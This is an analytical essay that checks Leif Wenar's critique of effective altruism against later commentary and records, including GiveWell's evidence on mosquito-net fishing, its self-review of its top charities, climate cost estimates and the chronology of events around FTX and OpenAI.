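EA returned to the news in September 2026, when the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" on X. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) called the result a "blood feud" with the Trump White House. Around the same time, the AI company Anthropic, which has close ties to the movement, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

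Newer criticism of effective altruism (EA) rarely mentions Wenar. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis links to the *Wired* essay, without naming Wenar, as an example of the objection that EA "flattens value to numbers in a spreadsheet". This is a loose summary, since Wenar also wanted GiveWell's numbers to be more complete.

Davis then sets this kind of criticism aside. He finds it hard to deny that a charity distributing malaria nets is a better choice than many others, and he thinks critics often go wrong by taking EA's account of itself at face value. He objects instead to how the movement spends its money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grantmaker, gave out roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and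 development. Davis argues that much of the AI money supports a small community of EA researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

If Davis is right, Wenar's most distinctive target accounts for less than a fifth of that budget. But the figures alone don't show that the AI grants are wasted, since grants for research on a new problem usually go to the few people already working on it.

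Money is again the main theme in Torres (2026), *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres begins with Bankman-Fried and moves on to the movement's luxuries, including an English country house that an EA organisation bought for $18.5 million. Wenar had mentioned the same house, along with a Czech castle and $500-a-head dinners. This overlap doesn't show that Torres took anything from Wenar, because people had argued publicly about the purchase in 2022, and Torres says that most EAs learned of it from Torres's own tweets.

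Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* rejects the idea that every being, in every place and time, has an equal moral claim on us, because human obligations and loves are "situated and embodied". Wenar also describes a surfer who helps people he knows, but uses him as an example of accountability, which is compatible with caring just as much about strangers.

Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, reports from an EA conference in New York in October 2025 and recalls feeling a similar resistance. When he first heard Singer's pond example, he wondered who this "fictitious kid" was and why he should send money to someone he knew nothing about. He and his friends were working on a farm at the time, and they attacked EA from every angle as they walked through its garden. He tried to forget the example, but it kept bothering him.

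Writers still disagree about what Bankman-Fried's fraud shows about effective altruism (EA). The introduction to *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), an interview with Antonin Broi in the French magazine *Le Grand Continent*, says that he used EA to appear virtuous and hide his fraud, whereas Wenar portrays him as the movement's perfect prophet. If Bankman-Fried was only pretending, his crimes reveal much more about how easily the movement trusted a rich donor than about its philosophy.

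David Edmonds, who wrote a 2025 book about Singer's thought experiment, takes a position between these two. In The New Republic's interview *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, he says the scandals came partly from the movement itself, because its turn to longtermism attracted Silicon Valley people who didn't share its founders' concern for the very poor. But he warns against exaggerating Bankman-Fried's role. The interview also covers the criticism that charity doesn't change who holds power. Edmonds thinks EAs' best answer is that they would fund structural change if someone showed it did the most good. Neither he nor the interviewer mentions Wenar.

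### The "deaths" of the title

Singer (2026) didn't mention Wenar in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, his 20 October response to the Trump administration, which had accused EAs of promoting "AI doom". He repeated the pond example in its original form and cited GiveWell's estimate that it had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. He also reported that most people familiar with EA's principles support it. Those people may not be typical, since someone who likes an idea is more likely to learn about it.

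If Wenar's title was a prediction, it has not come true so far. According to Compact, six grantmakers aligned with EA gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. Singer and *Le Grand Continent* both report that *The Economist* put EA on its cover in October 2026 as the century's biggest idea. *Le Grand Continent* also cites an estimate that Anthropic's success could send up to $156 billion to philanthropy, though nobody knows how much of it EAs would direct. Hostile writers now complain that EA has too much influence. Torres, for example, gave *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres, 2026) a subtitle about how EA "is taking over the world".

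Wenar may also have had in mind the deaths he blames on aid. Neither the movement's growth nor how often a critic is cited has any bearing on whether that accusation is true. A charity evaluator can become richer and more famous while leaving real harms out of its accounts.

Effective altruism's reputation has suffered more than its funding. Compact says that the FTX collapse and other scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the label, although the ideas survived. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement by listing its work on malaria and housing, and complains that much of the movement has stayed silent while the administration and the media single out EA and AI safety. She writes that the public now knows the movement for the belief that AI will kill everyone, which many of its members don't hold.

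## The essay's claims checked against data and records

### Fishing with malaria nets

Wenar wrote that malaria nets are "also great for catching fish" and cited a New York Times report that overfishing with them was threatening food supplies across Africa. According to an EA Forum member's quotation of the passage, he dated the report to 2016, but it came out in 2015. GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* followed in February of that year.

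GiveWell's answer mostly concerned how many people use their nets properly. It recommended the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which required follow-up surveys in which interviewers went into houses to look for the nets. Six months after an AMF distribution, 80 to 90 per cent of households had them hanging. For distributions in general, GiveWell put use at 60 to 80 per cent. Its cost-effectiveness estimate already allowed for people who didn't sleep under their nets, but not for damage to fish stocks. GiveWell replied that the newspaper had cited one study of how many households fished with the nets and none linking the nets to falling catches. Madagascar's industrial shrimp catch, for example, had dropped from 8,652 tons in 2002 to 3,143 in 2010, but that could have had causes other than mosquito nets.

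Research confirms that people fish with mosquito nets. Minakawa, Dida and colleagues (2008), in *Unforeseen misuses of bed nets in fishing villages along Lake Victoria*, counted 283 nets that people in seven villages were using to dry fish, 72 of which they also fished with. McLean, Byanaku and colleagues (2014), in *Fishing with bed nets on Lake Tanganyika*, surveyed 196 randomly chosen households in seven Tanzanian villages and found that 87 per cent had fished with a bed net at some point. Larsen, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *Widespread mosquito net fishing in the Barotse floodplain*, interviewed fishery staff and traditional leaders in western Zambia, who all reported that people there regularly fished with mosquito nets. Short, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mosquito nets in fisheries*, made a rapid global assessment because there was so little evidence of how common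 the practice was.

Most of these researchers went to fishing communities, so their figures are weak evidence of how other recipients use their nets. A survey in coastal Kenya, which GiveWell cites, found that households were fishing with only 6 of 2,786 nets. Jones and Unsworth (2019) called fishing "a primary use" of the nets in *The perverse fisheries consequences of mosquito net malaria prophylaxis in East Africa*, and the blog post *Mosquito Net Fishing* (2019) made a similar objection to that claim. Jones and Unsworth's own research was about what the nets catch, and it found that people were removing large numbers of young fish, including commercially important species, from coastal seagrass meadows. Other fisheries researchers think catching small fish can be sustainable, because small species replace themselves quickly.

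GiveWell's *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of these harms with the lives saved. GiveWell guesses that a quarter of people who fish use nets from campaigns, that they catch less than people using ordinary gear, and that they would have caught more than half of those fish without the nets. On these assumptions, the nets make fishing about 4 per cent more intense. After adjusting for fisheries that can withstand this increase, and for the nets' fine mesh and insecticide, GiveWell estimates that the nets reduce the number of fish by about 2 per cent for five years.

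Fish provides only about 4 per cent of the protein people eat in sub-Saharan Africa, and GiveWell assumes they would replace half of any loss with other food. In a campaign covering a million people, the resulting malnutrition would kill about one child under five. GiveWell raises this to two to allow for lost income, insecticide in food and other harms. It makes a separate estimate for "hot spots", where nearly everyone fishes with nets and people were already overfishing. The table gives its central estimates, with benefits and harms converted into deaths of young children.

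| Per million people covered | Typical area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the nets | 882 | 529 |
| Harms from fishing with them | 2 | 182 |
| Benefits minus harms | 880 | 347 |

A campaign in a hot spot is worth about 60 per cent less than one elsewhere. Roughly two-thirds of that loss comes from people sleeping under their nets for less time, and the rest from harm to fisheries. GiveWell thinks that fewer than one in 200 nets go to hot spots, but it doesn't know how to identify these places in advance. It also thinks it plausible that campaigns there do more harm than good.

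Many of these inputs are guesses, and GiveWell is judging a programme it has funded heavily. It knows of no study comparing fish stocks in places with and without net campaigns. AMF thinks fishing with the nets is far rarer than GiveWell estimates, but its surveys don't specifically ask about it. Even so, the harm in a typical area would have to be more than 400 times GiveWell's central estimate to cancel the benefits. The evidence for those benefits is much better, since it comes from 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants.

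GiveWell's total leaves out the fish themselves. *Is mosquito net fishing really net positive* estimates that people using mosquito nets kill at least a billion fish a year, most of which would otherwise have escaped. Anyone who gives fish much moral weight could reach a different total, though it would also depend on how those fish would otherwise have lived and died.

The Zambian leaders whom Larsen and colleagues interviewed opposed ending net distribution because they credited the nets with a dramatic fall in malaria. They wanted more education, better enforcement of fishing laws and the removal of old nets. Wenar wants donors to listen to this kind of local judgement, which in this case favours continuing to distribute nets.

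Wenar's charge that GiveWell stayed silent is partly fair. Besides the 2015 post, GiveWell interviewed Short in 2017, but it seems to have published no new analysis of its own as the studies came out. It says it investigated more deeply in 2025 partly because of recent criticism, and a footnote cites *Wired* as the latest publication to raise the issue. The essay therefore seems to have helped prompt some of the accounting Wenar wanted. The investigation lowered GiveWell's estimate of the campaigns' overall value by less than one per cent.

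### Who started the dispute about nets

The forum member who refused to read Wenar's *Open Letter* also accused him of starting "a news cycle about the harms of bednets". The member said the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had shared the claim about fishing because of the *Wired* essay.

Andreessen may have shared Wenar's essay, but he can't have got his claim about bed nets from it, because he made the claim before the essay appeared. According to *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping?*, he called the nets a "triple threat" based on a 2021 study. The journalist Dylan Matthews responded in Vox, in an article whose web address carries the date 25 January 2024. Two days later, according to Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), a user of X rated a fact-checking note that linked to the article. Wenar's essay appeared two months after that.

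Newspapers had covered mosquito net fishing long before either of them, so Wenar at most brought the criticism to a new audience. A reader of Quiggin's post linked to a Guardian report from January 2018, and Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Should we be worried about mosquito net fishing?* describes the criticism as at least a decade old.

The note on X quotes David Larsen, the study's lead author, who called nets "perhaps the most impactful medical intervention of this century" and cited an estimate that they had saved 20 to 25 million lives. Quiggin, posting as John Q, later wrote that Matthews had "thoroughly refuted" the claim about nets. That overstates the case, because Matthews wrote that there was "little research" on how net fishing affects fish or people. Matthews and Larsen give good reasons to reject Andreessen's conclusion, but net fishing could still harm fisheries.

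### Killings and other harms missing from the estimates

GiveWell replied to Wenar on the EA Forum that its research takes side effects into account, and that most if not all of the information in the essay was on GiveWell's website. It called parts of the essay "misleading or inaccurate". The comment links to an edited version of the response GiveWell gave *Wired* at the magazine's request, but doesn't list the errors itself.

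GiveWell's reply and Wenar's complaint can both be true, because a researcher can describe a harm in a report and still leave it out of the calculation. Wenar says this happened with New Incentives, the charity in his bandit example. Its staff handle cash because it pays families in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated. At least one forum member who defended GiveWell was surprised to learn that its figure for lives saved might not subtract deaths a charity had caused.

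Another commenter estimated how much the omission mattered. GiveWell's estimate for New Incentives was $4,559 per life saved, so $100,000 would save about 21.9 lives. The commenter supposed that every $100,000 also led to two killings and calculated a new cost of $4,776 per life, but that figure subtracts only one death, leaving 20.9 lives. Subtracting two would leave 19.9 and raise the cost to about $5,020 per life, 10 per cent above GiveWell's estimate.

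Nobody has suggested that the real rate is anywhere near this high. The commenter chose it to show that even an absurd assumption would change little, and that point holds despite the mistake. At two killings per $10 million donated, also a hypothetical rate, the cost per life saved would rise by about $4.

The commenter also thought it unreasonable to hold a charity responsible for a crime against it, at least without evidence that its work had provoked unusual violence. Another replied that GiveWell includes so many small factors that it could plausibly include this one. For a cost-effectiveness estimate, though, blame matters less than whether the two people would have lived if the charity had kept no cash there. If the bandit would otherwise have robbed and killed somebody else, the charity's effect on the number of deaths may be zero. If he came only for its money, the deaths belong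 in the estimate even though the charity did nothing wrong.

Wenar also wanted GiveWell's front page to show the number of deaths it believes it has caused. One forum member liked the idea of separate totals, because people disagree about whether a benefit to one person cancels a harm to another. But such a number could easily mislead, because many readers would think the vaccines or nets had killed people, when the case Wenar describes is a robbery.

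### GiveWell's review of its own work

Other gaps in GiveWell's estimates mattered much more than bandits or fishing. Between August and November 2023, its staff looked for flaws in their own research on its four top charities, a practice called red teaming. About five researchers, most of them new to the subject, spent two weeks on each charity, and between one and four outside experts commented on each. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists four mistakes and ten issues that GiveWell had neglected. None significantly changed GiveWell's view that these charities are among the best places to donate.

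One of GiveWell's mistakes was to underestimate how many people would have got a net anyway. It had assumed only about 5 per cent, based on trials from some 30 years earlier. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, puts the share of children under five who would use a net without a campaign at 23 to 29 per cent in four African countries. The correction cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of the nets there by 20 to 25 per cent but changed no grants.

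Another was to rely on a single source for how many people die of a disease. After comparing several, GiveWell sent over $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad, where it had underestimated deaths, and decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the disease burden. It also re-estimated how quickly vaccination would have spread without New Incentives' payments, which made that programme look 8 to 20 per cent more cost-effective. GiveWell thinks the review led it to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to withhold about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million.

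These findings support Wenar's view that GiveWell's precise figures can rest on weak assumptions. They give less support to his emphasis on side effects, because the biggest corrections concerned who already had nets and how many people were dying.

GiveWell also said it had made a mistake by having too little contact with outside experts, which resembles Wenar's complaint that EAs get too little feedback from outside. Its staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 in 2023, and GiveWell believes this helped it avoid about $4 million in grants. But GiveWell finished the review four months before Wenar's essay appeared, and there is no evidence that he caused the change.

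Wenar's criticism still applies to accountability, because meeting experts does not make a funder accountable to the people who receive aid. In 2023 David McGuire, of a group that develops tools against malarial mosquitoes, told GiveWell that funders of nets had relied too little on malaria experts in Africa, although he thought nets were a good investment overall. In 2025 GiveWell described its discussions with outside experts and local people about net fishing as "relatively limited".

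### African life expectancy

MacAskill's figures show life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rising by 19.3 years, or about 53 per cent, from its 1950 level, but they don't show how much of the rise came from aid. They would look the same if economic growth, better government or cheaper medicines had caused it. Wenar was therefore right to object to them as evidence for aid, though by his own account MacAskill went on to add qualifications.

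Quiggin calculated that aid would have been a bargain even if it had added only one year to life expectancy, about 5 per cent of the rise MacAskill cited. He put total spending on aid at nearly $1 trillion, so each extra year of someone's life would have cost no more than about $1,000.

Quiggin's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes the one added year, so he shows only how little aid would need to have achieved to be worth the money. Studies of particular programmes give better evidence of what it did achieve. GiveWell estimates from the trials that sleeping under a treated net cuts deaths from malaria by 40 to 55 per cent. It also cites World Health Organization figures showing that the share of people in sub-Saharan Africa with access to a net rose from 5 per cent in 2000 to 68 per cent in 2021. Together these make it very likely that nets contributed to longer lives. MacAskill's case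 would have been stronger if he had started with this evidence.

### A dollar a ton

Wenar's criticism of the Clean Air Task Force figure has held up better than his other complaints about numbers. The figure came from a 2018 report by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. On the EA Forum, a commenter who works on climate change within effective altruism wrote that MacAskill and EA "deserve the roasting on this one". The commenter called the report a terrible basis for the figure and said its section on protecting forests underestimated costs at least tenfold, or 200-fold after allowing for forests that don't survive.

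A second climate specialist disputed the first one's account of Founders Pledge's work but agreed that MacAskill shouldn't have used the 2018 report as his main evidence. The second specialist recalled advising against it at the time and suggesting a broader argument, that lobbying can redirect much larger sums and help new technologies become cheaper. But the first specialist thought Founders Pledge's recent reports still depended too much on guesswork and on the organisations it funds.

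So two people who disagreed about much else both accepted Wenar's main point. The Clean Air Task Force could still be a reasonable choice for a donor. MacAskill was comparing donations with personal changes such as recycling, and donations could still prevent more emissions even if his cost estimate were far too low. If the true cost were $100 a ton, a hundred times his figure, $3,000 a year would prevent 30 tons of emissions, which is more than an average American produces. But nobody in the exchange showed that the true cost is $100 a ton or less, and a donor who believed the original figure would have expected to prevent 3,000 tons.

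### Bankman-Fried, Karnofsky and OpenAI

Nobody seriously disputes the basic facts about Bankman-Fried's career and conviction that Wenar relies on. Whether EA's philosophy produced the fraud is much harder to check. Figures on whether people who earn to give commit fraud more often than others in finance would help, but neither Wenar nor his critics offer any. A single case fits both Wenar's explanation and the view that Bankman-Fried would have cheated whatever he believed.

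The essay's chronology is easier to test. According to a forum commenter, Wenar says that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, started working at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, after FTX launched its charitable fund, and that EA's allies joined OpenAI's board after the launch too. The fund opened in February 2022. By then, Karnofsky had been at Open Philanthropy for years, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors most often associated with EA, had joined the board.

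If the commenter summarised the essay correctly, Wenar got the order of events wrong in both cases. The mistake weakens any suggestion that the FTX fund gave EAs their influence at OpenAI, since they had it before the fund existed. It doesn't change Bankman-Fried's guilt or how readily the movement accepted his money.
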